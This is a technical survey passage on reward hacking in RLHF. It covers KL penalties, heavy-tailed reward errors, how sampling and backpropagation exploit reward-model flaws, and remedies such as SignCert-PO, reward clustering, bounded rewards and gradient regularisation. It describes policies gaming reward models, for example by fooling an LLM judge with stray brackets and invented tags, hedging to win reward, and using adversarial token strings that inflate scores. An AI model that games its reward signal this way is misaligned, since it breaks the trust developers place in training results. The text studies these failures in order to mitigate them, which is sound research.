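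Stopping training sooner can still be very useful. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO. Its proxy reward kept rising while its win rate against the starting model fell. Increasing the KL penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and raised the win rate. Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty for the plateau in their gold reward. When they reduced the coefficient to 0.001, the gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations after its peak, compared with at most 0.007 at coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05.

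A strong penalty also holds back real improvement. Ackermann and colleagues note that it slows training and that some recent projects with rule-based rewards have dropped it. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, object that it restricts the policy token by token. They instead penalise responses whose representations inside the reward model are outliers relative to those of the starting policy's responses. Other options include resetting the reference model during training, regularising the policy's gradient, and retraining the reward model on new responses.

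### When the errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model makes extreme errors often enough. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

The result depends on the tail of the reward distribution, meaning how quickly high scores become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Power laws are heavy-tailed, unlike normal distributions.

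Suppose that ordinary responses score about 0 and that the policy occasionally gives a response with a mistaken score of s. If it does so one time in s, the average proxy reward rises by 1. The KL this requires depends on how rare such responses are under the reference model:

| Mistaken score s | How often the policy uses it | KL if its reference probability is 1/s³ | KL if its reference probability is e^(−s) |
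|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.00 |

With the light tail in the last column, the KL needed per unit of proxy reward stays near 1 nat. With the heavy tail, it falls towards zero as the policy exploits rarer and more extreme errors, and no fixed coefficient β can prevent this. More generally, the theorem shows that if the reward under the reference model is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any reward target and any positive KL limit, some policy has an average proxy reward above the target and a KL below the limit.

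If the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy is no better than the reference model and hardly any worse on average, because the two behave almost identically. The "catastrophe" is that the proxy reward rises sharply while the true reward does not improve.

The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both keep growing, though they consider the failure more plausible when the trainer holds KL at a fixed target. A language model with a maximum response length has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards have a maximum and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. For such a model, the theorem is a guide to what happens when the scores follow a heavy-tailed pattern over a wide range.

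The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not seem to have this problem. Starling 7B, an open reward model, gave close to normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for high-scoring token sequences, but the best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by about 0.02. These tests covered only two fairly small reward models, and a stronger search might find more extreme scores.

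Light-tailed error does not by itself prevent the true reward from falling. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper bound, then lowering β towards zero raises the true reward without limit. Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall, so at least one of these conditions must fail in practice, and Kwa and colleagues suspect it is independence. In the three-token example, the error is bounded and therefore light-tailed, but it is not independent of the true reward, because the only error belongs to a token with no true value.

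Errors that depend on the true reward can do harm even when they average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a true reward that follows a standard normal distribution and a reward model that errs only on responses whose true reward is between −1 and 1, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. A proxy score of 6 is far more likely to come from a mediocre response with a large error than from a response that is truly that good, since only about one in a billion are. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores therefore yields responses with a true reward of about 1 at most.

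*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors in the learned reward follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true reward, the learned and true rewards are negatively correlated among the highest scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to errors that depend on the true reward.

The simplest protection against heavy tails is to bound the reward. Fu and colleagues recommend passing the difference between the response's score and a reference response's score through a sigmoid, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. This also reduces the variance of the returns that PPO's value network has to predict, but it doesn't change which response the reward model ranks first. In the three-token example, a sigmoid centred on the initial average of 0.5 raises the best achievable true reward only from 0.38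 to 0.41, and the policy still puts most of its probability on C when β is small. Another remedy is to replace KL with a different divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that a Rényi divergence limits the proxy reward at any fixed budget, even for some heavy-tailed rewards, though its condition on the tails excludes power laws.

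### Comparing estimators fairly

Overoptimisation makes it easy to misjudge a gradient estimator. Suppose two estimators train the three-token policy for the same number of steps. The noisier one reaches a KL of 0.30 and a true reward of 0.38, while the more efficient one reaches a KL of 1.06 and a true reward of 0.27. Both policies lie on the same curve of true reward against KL, and the more efficient estimator moved its policy further along it. Stopping that run at a KL of 0.30 would have given the same true reward of 0.38, so the result is not evidence that the noisier estimator resists reward hacking.

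A fair comparison of methods measures true reward at equal KL or equal proxy reward, ideally along the whole curve. At a KL of 1.06, best-of-8 and the KL-penalised optimum have similar proxy rewards (1.55 and 1.59) but true rewards of 0.41 and 0.27, so in this case the methods respond differently to the reward model's error.

KL and proxy reward are both imperfect yardsticks. Gao and colleagues caution against using KL to compare different methods because some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either reward, while small, well-aimed ones can greatly alter its behaviour. They found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, but that the two looked much more alike when plotted against proxy reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) likewise finds that best-of-n comes close to the highest proxy reward possible at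 each KL, while PPO and GRPO stay well below it. Using both measures guards against the weaknesses of each. For Gumbel-Softmax, both should be measured on ordinary sampled text, because a soft token's score doesn't correspond to anything a user would read.

The judge of true reward must be independent of the reward model used in training. Wang and colleagues found that reward models scored text from their own model family 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations higher, relative to the gold reward, than reward models from other families did. They used gold models from two families and checked them with judges from a third. Raychev and colleagues used a single gold judge from the same family as their policies and reward models. It agreed with readers' votes on 79% of human-written story pairs, but they note that this doesn't show that it is reliable on stories the trained policies wrote. A limited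 check with a different judge was inconclusive.

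## How does sampling-based training exploit reward-model errors?

A score-function method can reinforce a reward-model error only after the policy samples a response that benefits from it. Suppose a response has a probability of one in a million and the reward model overrates it, giving it an advantage of 5. The exact gradient for its logit is then only 0.000005. The REINFORCE estimate of this gradient has the same average, but it is close to zero until the response is sampled, when it jumps to nearly 5.

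### How training finds an exploit

The chance that 100,000 samples contain this response at least once is about 10% (1 − 0.999999^100,000). A run of 2,000 steps with 256 responses per step draws about half a million samples, which raises the chance to 40%.

Once a response that the reward model overrates has been sampled, its probability can grow quickly. Suppose the response is 100 tokens long, has a one-in-a-million chance of being sampled, and one update makes each token 5% more probable. The whole response becomes about 130 times as probable, or one in 7,600, so the next 100,000 samples will contain it about 13 times. Each of those samples raises its probability again, as long as its score stays above the baseline.

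This calculation assumes that an exploit earns reward only when it is complete, but many exploits can build up gradually. Suppose a pattern consists of 20 stylistic choices, each of which the policy makes half the time. The complete pattern has a probability of about one in a million. If the reward model gives a little extra for each choice, however, training can reinforce the choices before the complete pattern ever appears. An average response already contains ten of them, and the gradient favours all 20 from the first batch. Once each choice has a probability of 90%, 12% of responses contain the full pattern.

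Real examples look more like this gradual kind. Ono and colleagues show a summary from a policy trained with Dr. GRPO that is a string of fragments separated by slashes, with several phrases repeated. Fu and colleagues asked a policy trained with PPO for slides on chip design in aerospace, and it produced ornate nonsense about "enchanting architectural mosaics". The starting policies would almost never have written such texts, so training probably reached them through many smaller changes that each raised the score.

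### Does noise protect the policy?

Sampling noise offers some protection against exploits that work only as complete responses. If 100 developers each trained the same policy on 100,000 samples, about 90 would never sample an exploit with a one-in-a-million probability. Training on the exact gradient would raise the exploit's probability in all 100 cases, though extremely slowly at first.

Ackermann and colleagues cite a second possible benefit. Stochastic gradient descent tends to end up in flat regions, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the score, and they argue that reward models are more accurate there. They do not test how much of this effect comes from sampling noise.

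Noise does little to prevent training from exploiting common errors. In the three-token example, the overrated token C has a probability of 10%, so a group of eight samples contains at least one C 57% of the time.

Reward hacking also happens without noise in the gradient. Ono and colleagues built a small simulation with eight responses: three good, three bad, and two that the reward model overrates. The policy starts with equal probability on each response and follows the exact gradient. It converges on the two overrated responses, and the true reward collapses.

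In their language-model experiments, they also varied the group size while keeping the total batch size the same. A larger group gives a less noisy baseline. Dr. GRPO's final win rate was 26.2% with groups of 4, 21.0% with 8 and 23.2% with 16, so the noisier baseline made little difference. This is a weak test, because two of the three figures come from single runs and the exploits were probably not rare.

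Noise that merely slows training does not count as protection, because stopping a more efficient run early has the same effect. The best argument for noise is therefore only that it may keep a training run from finding rare exploits that give no partial credit along the way.

### Reward variance and the speed of learning

A more accurate reward model has fewer errors to exploit, but accuracy alone doesn't make it effective for training. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits Razin and colleagues (2025) with the idea that rewards must also vary enough to give the policy a learning signal.

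The exact gradient p_i(r_i − J) shows why. Adding up its size over all tokens gives

Σ_i p_i |r_i − J| ≤ standard deviation of the reward under the policy

If the policy's responses all score nearly the same, every gradient is small, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

Suppose a reward model scores A 0.51 and both B and C 0.50. This ranking is correct, since A is best and the other two are equally bad. But the gradient for A's logit is only 0.0021, compared with 0.21 under the true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The flawed reward model, which scores A, B and C as 1, 0 and 2, initially raises the true reward about 100 times as fast as the first model, although it later drives the policy towards C.

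How much rewards vary also depends on the policy. If the policy gives the same answer 99% of the time, its rewards will usually vary little, however the reward model scores the alternatives.

Viswanathan and colleagues object that variance in reward-model scores helps the policy learn only when it reflects differences in response quality. Score differences between equally good responses are errors, and if these errors follow a pattern, the policy can learn to exploit them. Larger steps speed up learning from both real quality differences and errors.

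### How normalisation magnifies small errors

GRPO compensates for low variance by dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four responses score 0.701, 0.700, 0.699 and 0.700. Their mean is 0.700 and their standard deviation is 0.00071, so their advantages are 1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0. Rewards of 1, 0, −1 and 0 give the same advantages. Fu and colleagues prove that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged.

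(Some implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.0001, the largest advantage falls only from 1.41 to 1.24.)

If these differences of 0.001 are random, their effects on the policy cancel out over many prompts and only add noise. But they don't cancel out if the reward model consistently gives slightly higher scores to, for example, longer answers. On prompts where all the answers are equally good, GRPO then favours length as strongly as it favours correctness on other prompts. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages here would be only 0.001, 0, −0.001 and 0.

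Normalisation does, however, limit the effect of large errors. If seven of eight responses have the same score and one scores higher, GRPO gives the outlier an advantage of √7, or 2.65, whether it scores 1 point higher or 1,000. With Dr. GRPO, the advantage would be 0.875 in the first case and 875 in the second. Dividing by the standard deviation gives some protection against extreme errors but makes tiny ones matter more.

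### SignCert-PO: discounting doubtful advantages

Training makes a response more probable when its advantage is positive and less probable when it is negative. Ono and colleagues propose Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO), which reduces the influence of responses whose advantage could switch sign under a small change in the reward model.

The reward model's last layer is linear, so r = w·h + b, where h is the network's final internal state for a response. In Dr. GRPO, the advantage of response j is then w·(h_j − h̄), where h̄ is the group's average state. Changing w by a vector of length ε changes this advantage by at most ε‖h_j − h̄‖. The smallest change that can reverse the sign therefore has length

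Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, which gives the advantage's least favourable value under any change in w of length up to ε. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 1, but one is at a distance of 2 from the group's average state and the other is at 10. Their values of Δ_j are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the first keeps 60% of its advantage. The second gets an advantage of −1, so training makes it less probable.

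The trainer chooses a fraction q, and the method sets ε for each batch to reverse the sign of that fraction of the responses. The best setting for the smallest policy was q = 0.4. Reversing the sign of 40% of the responses is much more drastic than ignoring a few doubtful samples.

The experiments used summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and general instructions (AlpacaFarm). A stronger model labelled the training comparisons and also judged the results. This table gives the percentage of responses that the judge preferred to a reference response:

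| Task and policy | Before RL | Dr. GRPO | Best other method | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 (AdvPO) | 60.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 (BSPO) | 66.0 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 (AdvPO) | 72.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 (AdvPO) | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 (UWO) | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 (AdvPO) | 50.8 |

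(AdvPO penalises rewards that the reward model is uncertain about, UWO penalises disagreement among several reward models, and BSPO discourages responses unlike those the policy originally gave.)

SignCert-PO's largest gain, on Pythia 1B, comes mostly from avoiding a late collapse. Dr. GRPO peaked at 55.8%, so stopping it then would have cut SignCert-PO's lead from 39 percentage points to between 4 and 6. SignCert-PO takes almost no extra time, because the reward model already computes h.

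Ono and colleagues also used an independent judge, Gemma 3 27B, but only for Pythia 1B on TL;DR. Gemma is from a different model family than the policies and reward models. Under this judge, SignCert-PO's summaries beat the references 43.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for Dr. GRPO. The win rates were much lower, but the methods ranked in the same order.

SignCert-PO failed in several cases:

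- With a KL coefficient of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed under both SignCert-PO and Dr. GRPO.
- For Qwen 1.5B on TL;DR, SignCert-PO did worse than Dr. GRPO at every value of q. Its win rate fell from 66.0% at q = 0.1 to 53.6% at q = 0.5, compared with 66.9% for Dr. GRPO.
- When the Pythia 1B reward model had overfitted to 2.3 million comparisons, Dr. GRPO reached 64.1%, while SignCert-PO reached between 43.0% and 56.1%, depending on q.

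The win rate depends heavily on q. On Pythia 1B with the standard reward model, it was 20.3% at q = 0.1 and 60.0% at q = 0.4. Ono and colleagues chose the settings for every method using the gold model's judgements on the evaluation prompts. A developer without a gold model would need another way to choose them.

A simpler version that uses only the size of the advantage and ignores the internal states reached 54.3% on Pythia 1B. Most of the improvement therefore comes from treating small advantages as unreliable, since a modest error can reverse their sign.

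This does not help with large, confident errors. In the earlier group of A, B, B and C, Dr. GRPO's advantages are 0.25, −0.75, −0.75 and 1.25. If the simpler version subtracts 0.3 from the size of each, they become −0.05, −0.45, −0.45 and 0.95. Training now slightly lowers the probability of the good token A and still strongly raises that of the overrated token C. The full method would catch C only if its internal state were unusual enough for the group. Ono and colleagues also point out that a large error on one response shifts the group's mean, which can give the other responses' advantages the wrong sign.

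### Grouping rewards into levels

Small differences in score cause no harm if the trainer treats them as ties. Viswanathan and colleagues call a reward model oversensitive when it scores equally good answers differently. They tested Skywork V1, a widely used reward model, on several answers to a prompt that asked for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah both won titles there that year, but Djokovic scored −1.3 and Farah scored −19.3. Jack Sock, who didn't win a title there that year, scored −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

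Their method, reward clustering, works without retraining the reward model:

1. Score each response four times while randomly switching off 2% of the reward model's internal units. The spread of the scores estimates how uncertain the model is.
2. For each pair of responses, calculate the probability that their rewards differ by less than a chosen amount.
3. Group the responses so that every pair within a group has a high enough probability of being a tie.
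4. Replace the rewards with whole numbers that rank the groups.

The four responses that scored about 0.700 would normally end up in one group, with equal rewards and no advantage for any of them. Whole-number levels also limit the effect of extreme scores, since the top group ranks only one level above the next, however large the gap between their scores.

Viswanathan and colleagues prove that suitable levels can remove oversensitivity without making it harder to tell good responses from bad ones. They assume that the reward model's errors are smaller than half the gap between neighbouring levels of quality, which rules out a case like token C, where a bad response outscores a good one. Clustering might merge C with A, but it could never rank C below A.

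In practice, clustering makes reward models rank fewer unequal pairs of answers correctly. On test prompts with several acceptable answers, clustering the scores of GRM, another reward model, raised the share of equally good pairs that it treated as ties from 41.4% to 78.5%, but lowered the share of unequal pairs that it ranked correctly from 97.0% to 82.6%. Both changes were smaller for Skywork V1, where ties rose from 42.4% to 52.5% and correct rankings fell from 99.2% to 97.4%.

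One experiment used reward models built with a known flaw to test whether clustering prevents reward hacking. In 80% of the training comparisons, the preferred response followed the instructions correctly. In the other 20%, both responses were equally correct or incorrect, and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly". A Llama policy with 8 billion parameters, trained on the raw scores, first got better at following instructions and then got worse as it hedged more. A policy trained on clustered rewards hedged less and kept most of its accuracy. Clipping extreme rewards worked well when 10% of the comparisons favored hedging, but failed badly at 20%.

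They then trained the same policy against four public reward models, with three runs for each setting, and tested it on tasks with checkable answers. These tests don't depend on a judge that might share the reward model's preferences. On MATH, a set of competition problems on which the policy started at 47.2%, the average accuracy after training was:

| Reward model | β = 0.01, raw | β = 0.01, clustered | β = 0.05, raw | β = 0.05, clustered |
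|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

Clustering helped most where raw rewards hurt the policy most. With ArmoRM, it prevented much of the drop in accuracy, but the policy still ended below its starting accuracy. With the better reward models, the gains from clustering were small.

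Viswanathan and colleagues report no significant losses in 24 comparisons across three sets of tasks, but the 33.4% result for Skywork V2 shows the limits of that claim. One of the three runs failed because the policy answered the examples in its prompt instead of the question. The standard deviation was 28.3 points, so even an 18-point drop in the average did not count as significant.

Clustering also made training take about 15% longer. The trainer has to set the tie thresholds separately for each reward model, which Viswanathan and colleagues did using 13 handwritten prompts. They tested only one policy model and one training algorithm, GRPO.

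### Bounding the reward

Fu and colleagues recommend a bounded reward called Preference As Reward (PAR). PAR subtracts a reference response's score from the response's score and applies a sigmoid to the difference. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a judge would prefer the response to the reference.

The sigmoid is steepest when the two scores are equal, so a given increase in the policy's score raises the reward most early in training. The first point above the reference adds 0.23 to the reward, while going from 5 points above to 6 adds only 0.004. In the experiments, several methods began to hack the reward when the raw score reached about 6, and PAR kept the raw score below that level.

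In Fu and colleagues' PPO experiments with a Gemma policy, the judge was DeepSeek-V3, which played no part in training the reward model. The table shows how often it preferred the trained policy to the model before reinforcement learning, after adjusting for length:

| Reward used in training | After one epoch | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipped score | 0.0% | 70.6% |
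| Average of several reward models' weights (WARM) | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Score rescaled to between 0 and 1 (Minmax) | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

At the end of the epoch, PAR performs far better than raw rewards. But their best checkpoints are about equally good, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR doesn't improve peak performance. Its advantage is that the trainer doesn't have to stop at exactly the right moment, which is hard to identify without a reliable judge. PAR's win rate also held up over two epochs, while those of Minmax and WARM fell. Even so, Fu and colleagues expect hacking to appear if training continues long enough.

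PAR requires a reference response. Using one reference worked about as well as averaging over ten, but applying a sigmoid to the raw score without a reference did much worse.

PAR made only a slight difference with GRPO, and one likely reason is that GRPO normalises rewards. If four responses score 4, 5, 5 and 6 points above the reference, the sigmoid compresses their rewards into a range of less than 0.02. GRPO then rescales them to advantages of −1.65, 0.31, 0.31 and 1.04. The sigmoid still changes the relative sizes of the advantages, but it no longer weakens the overall policy update when the scores are high.

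Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking in their GRPO runs even without PAR, and suggest that this is because GRPO has no value network. That can't be a general explanation, since Ono and colleagues saw severe reward hacking with Dr. GRPO, which has no value network either. Late in Fu and colleagues' GRPO runs, the proxy reward fell along with the win rate, so these runs don't show what GRPO does under strong optimisation.

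### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues leave the rewards alone and try to steer the policy towards regions where the reward model is accurate. Their method, gradient regularisation, subtracts a penalty for steep gradients:

maximise J − γ‖∇J‖²

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty. The theoretical argument has three steps:

1. Penalising the gradient leads training towards flat maxima, where small changes to the policy's parameters hardly change the proxy reward.
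2. At a flat maximum, small changes to a response are also unlikely to change the proxy reward much.
3. If the true quality of similar responses is similar, a large difference between their proxy rewards must be an error. A policy that avoids such differences therefore stays where the reward model makes fewer errors of this kind.

Suppose similar responses differ in true reward by at most 0.1, and 10% of the policy's response pairs are similar but differ in proxy reward by more than 2. By the formula for the third step, the reward model's loss on pairs from this policy is then at least 2 × (σ(2) − σ(0.1))² × 0.1 ≈ 0.025 higher than it would be with the true rewards.

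The second step assumes that the policy adds normally distributed noise to a continuous action. Text is discrete and has no obvious measure of distance, so the argument motivates the penalty for language models but doesn't prove that it works. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning instead. They also note that the reward model may have maxima that are flat but wrong, and that the penalty could then make hacking worse. In the three-token example, this happens with a policy that always picks C. Every reward it receives equals the average, so the gradient is zero and the penalty is too.

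Estimating the penalty's own gradient adds little to training time. The trainer computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again on the same responses, and uses the difference between the two results. In one experiment, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

On AlpacaFarm, gradient regularisation without a KL penalty gave the best results for all three sizes of Qwen policy. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, had a win rate of 59.2% with gradient regularisation, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with no regularisation. However, the judge, GPT-4.1 Nano, had also labelled the training comparisons, so it was not independent.

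An experiment on school mathematics problems gives stronger evidence because the answers can be checked. There the reward came from a language model that compared the policy's answer with the correct one and gave it a score from 1 to 5. Without regularisation, policies learned to fool this judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, and the norm of the gradient rose as they did so. The true accuracy was:

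| Regularisation | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The same policies did even better with a rule that checked the answer directly, reaching 56.2% and 75.7% with gradient regularisation. The penalty therefore recovered much, but not all, of the performance lost to the flawed judge. The judge was a general language model following instructions, so the result may not fully apply to reward models trained on comparisons.

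### Reference resets

Ackermann and colleagues also study a less direct method, in which the trainer periodically replaces the reference model in the KL penalty with the current policy. Other researchers had proposed these resets to keep the penalty from dominating the reward as the policy moved away from the reference model.

In theory, resets should make overoptimisation worse. If training reached the ideal policy each time, two rounds with β = 1 would give the same result as one round with β = 0.5. In the three-token example, that would lower the true reward from 0.38 to 0.27. But on TL;DR, policies trained with resets did better than those trained with any fixed β, so the path training takes must also matter.

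Ackermann and colleagues again offer flatness as the explanation. After each reset, the gradient's norm rises sharply while the reward improves. If training continues after the reward has levelled off, the norm falls, and so does the reward model's loss on the policy's new responses. The next round then starts from a policy that the reward model scores more accurately. This requires many extra training steps after the reward has stopped rising.

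Resets raised the win rate on TL;DR from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B, from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B, and from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen 0.5B. For Qwen 1.5B, the win rate barely changed (82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them). The gold reward model that judged these results had also labelled the training data. On AlpacaFarm, resets did slightly worse than an ordinary KL penalty for two of the three policy sizes.

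These figures can't be compared with those for SignCert-PO. Both sets of experiments include Dr. GRPO with a Pythia 1B policy on TL;DR and the same gold reward model, but Dr. GRPO's win rate was 62.2% in one and 21.0% in the other. This gap is larger than the gain from either remedy, and differences in tuning, data or stopping time may explain it.

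## What does backpropagation take from the reward model that sampling does not?

Backpropagation uses the reward model's input gradient, which measures how much the score changes for a small change in each input number. Sampling uses only the score. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a hypothesis from earlier work that methods with direct access to this gradient are more prone to reward hacking.

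The hypothesis depends on three claims. First, the slopes contain errors that the scores do not. Second, backpropagation, unlike sampling, passes these errors on to the policy. Third, these errors lead the policy to worse outputs than errors in the scores alone would. How well these claims hold depends on whether the policy's outputs are continuous or discrete.

### Continuous outputs: the same average gradient

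Most experience with reward gradients comes from diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it over several steps. Each step outputs real numbers, so the trainer can differentiate through it without soft tokens. Score-function methods also work, as long as each step adds some randomness, which gives its output a probability density.

Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025), in *ReDiF*, note that both methods then estimate the same gradient on average. A single number x shows why. Suppose x follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the trainer wants the derivative of the average reward with respect to μ. The two estimators average

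score-function: E[ r(x) (x − μ)/σ² ]

pathwise: E[ r′(x) ]

Integration by parts turns one expression into the other. Raising μ moves every sample by the same amount, so the average reward changes at a rate equal to the reward's average slope. Mohamed and colleagues require the reward to be differentiable, which rules out rewards that jump, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A neural reward model normally meets this requirement well enough.

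The equality holds for a flawed reward model too. Take the earlier reward of x + 0.1 sin(100x), and treat the ripple, which makes the slope range from −9 to 11 instead of staying at 1, as the reward model's error. At μ = 0, the average gradient under both estimators is

1 + 10 exp( −(100σ)²/2 )

With σ = 1, the ripple cancels and the gradient is 1. With σ = 0.03 the gradient is 1.1, and with σ = 0.01 it is 7.1. The policy's randomness therefore determines how much of the error remains with either estimator. The estimators differ only at σ = 0, where the pathwise gradient is 11 because there is no smoothing, and the score-function estimator is unavailable because the output has no density.

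Tighkhorshid and colleagues argue that sampling is still safer. They say a pathwise method follows the input gradient exactly in every sample, while policy optimisation follows it only on average, smoothed by the policy's noise, and clips each update. They add that policy optimisation is "not immune" to reward hacking. The smoothing argument is weak when both methods use the same noise, because averaging pathwise gradients over many samples smooths them just as much. Clipping does set the two methods apart, but it is part of PPO, not of sampling in general, and a trainer can also limit the size of pathwise updates.

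The remaining difference is variance. If the reward is smooth, the less noisy pathwise estimate may bring the policy to overoptimisation sooner, but the trainer can correct for that by stopping earlier. Tighkhorshid and colleagues got better images from policy optimisation than from backpropagation with the same reward. However, their backpropagation runs also removed the randomness from generation and cut the backward pass short, and they acknowledge that the comparison reflects the combined effect of all these differences.

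Another explanation for reward hacking in diffusion models, from *Explore or Converge?* (2026), is that using the same reward at every denoising step encourages shortcuts that raise the reward at many steps without improving the image. This problem would not be specific to backpropagation, since REINFORCE also gives every token in a response the same advantage.

### Discrete outputs: scores between the tokens

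For text, the relaxed gradient and the sampled gradient differ on average, because the relaxed one also depends on how the reward model scores mixtures of tokens, which no judge compared.

Suppose a reward model scores a soft token as

w_A + 2w_C + 4w_A w_B

The last term is zero for every real token, because at least one of the two weights is zero. A, B and C still score 1, 0 and 2, so no test on real text could detect the extra term. But an even blend of A and B scores 1.5, more than either token alone.

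The slopes of this reward are 1 + 4w_B for A, 4w_A for B, and 2 for C. If the policy samples A, the slopes are 1, 4 and 2, which makes B look like the best replacement, although its reward is 0. The simple straight-through estimator multiplies these slopes by the derivatives of the policy's probabilities. This gives gradients of −0.57 for A, 0.66 for B and −0.09 for C, so the estimator pushes the worthless token B up and pushes A and C down. If the policy samples B, the slopes are 5, 0 and 2, and the signs of the gradients for A and B are reversed.

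These errors cancel only partly over many samples. The table gives the mean gradients for the original linear reward model, for the one above, and for a third whose extra term is 4w_B w_C:

| Score for a mixture | Estimator | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | REINFORCE or REBAR | 0.15 | −0.30 | 0.15 |
| w_A + 2w_C | Gumbel-Softmax, τ = 1 | 0.08 | −0.23 | 0.15 |
| w_A + 2w_C | Straight-through | 0.15 | −0.30 | 0.15 |
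| w_A + 2w_C + 4w_A w_B | Gumbel-Softmax, τ = 1 | 0.18 | −0.23 | 0.05 |
| w_A + 2w_C + 4w_A w_B | Straight-through | 0.44 | −0.44 | 0.01 |
| w_A + 2w_C + 4w_B w_C | Gumbel-Softmax, τ = 1 | −0.02 | −0.23 | 0.25 |
| w_A + 2w_C + 4w_B w_C | Straight-through | 0.01 | −0.35 | 0.34 |

With the A–B term, the policy by luck gets almost no push towards C, the token that the reward model overrates. With the B–C term, Gumbel-Softmax pushes C up more strongly than the exact gradient does, and slightly lowers the logit of the good token A.

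Some of these values are larger than any unbiased method could produce on average. Mohamed and colleagues show that the exact gradient equals the covariance between the reward and the derivative of the log-probability, so it can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. For C's logit, this limit is 0.67 × 0.30 = 0.20, well below the straight-through mean of 0.34. The scores of real text limit the exact gradient but not the reward model's slopes, which the straight-through method uses.

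REBAR's relaxed terms change individual estimates but cancel on average, so its mean stays correct. In the draw worked through earlier, the A–B term changes REBAR's estimate for C's logit from 0.77 to 0.42.

Mixtures can have more effect in longer texts, because the policy reads its own soft tokens as it generates. *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (2017), which used Gumbel-Softmax to train networks to exchange messages, warns that switching to discrete tokens after training can lead to "completely different dynamics". Maddison and colleagues observed a related gap in performance in networks that completed images of digits, at temperatures where the units tended to take values between the two permitted ones.

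With a learned reward, such a gap can produce a new kind of reward hacking, in which training raises the scores of soft tokens while the proxy reward of ordinary sampled text stays the same or falls. Straight-through methods avoid this form of reward hacking, but they still depend on the reward model's gradients at real tokens, which can be just as misleading.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a neural network's output changes a lot when it should change little or not at all. Slight alterations can have a large effect because the effects of changing many numbers add up. A response of 500 tokens, each with an embedding of 4,096 numbers, contains about 2 million numbers. Suppose the reward model's score has a slope of size 0.001 with respect to each number. Changing every number by 0.001 in the favourable direction then raises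 the score by about 2, enough to turn an even comparison into an 88% preference. Changes of the same size in random directions would typically move the score by only about 0.0014.

Reward models for reasoning can have this weakness too. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) reports that gradient search found token strings that inflate the scores of process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. The strings worked much better on some models than on others.

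However, training a policy is more constrained than constructing an adversarial example. The policy can only move probability between real tokens, rather than adjust embeddings freely, and it uses the same parameters for every prompt. Errors that affect single responses in arbitrary directions tend to cancel over many prompts. The dangerous errors are those that point the same way on most prompts, such as a preference for a certain style.

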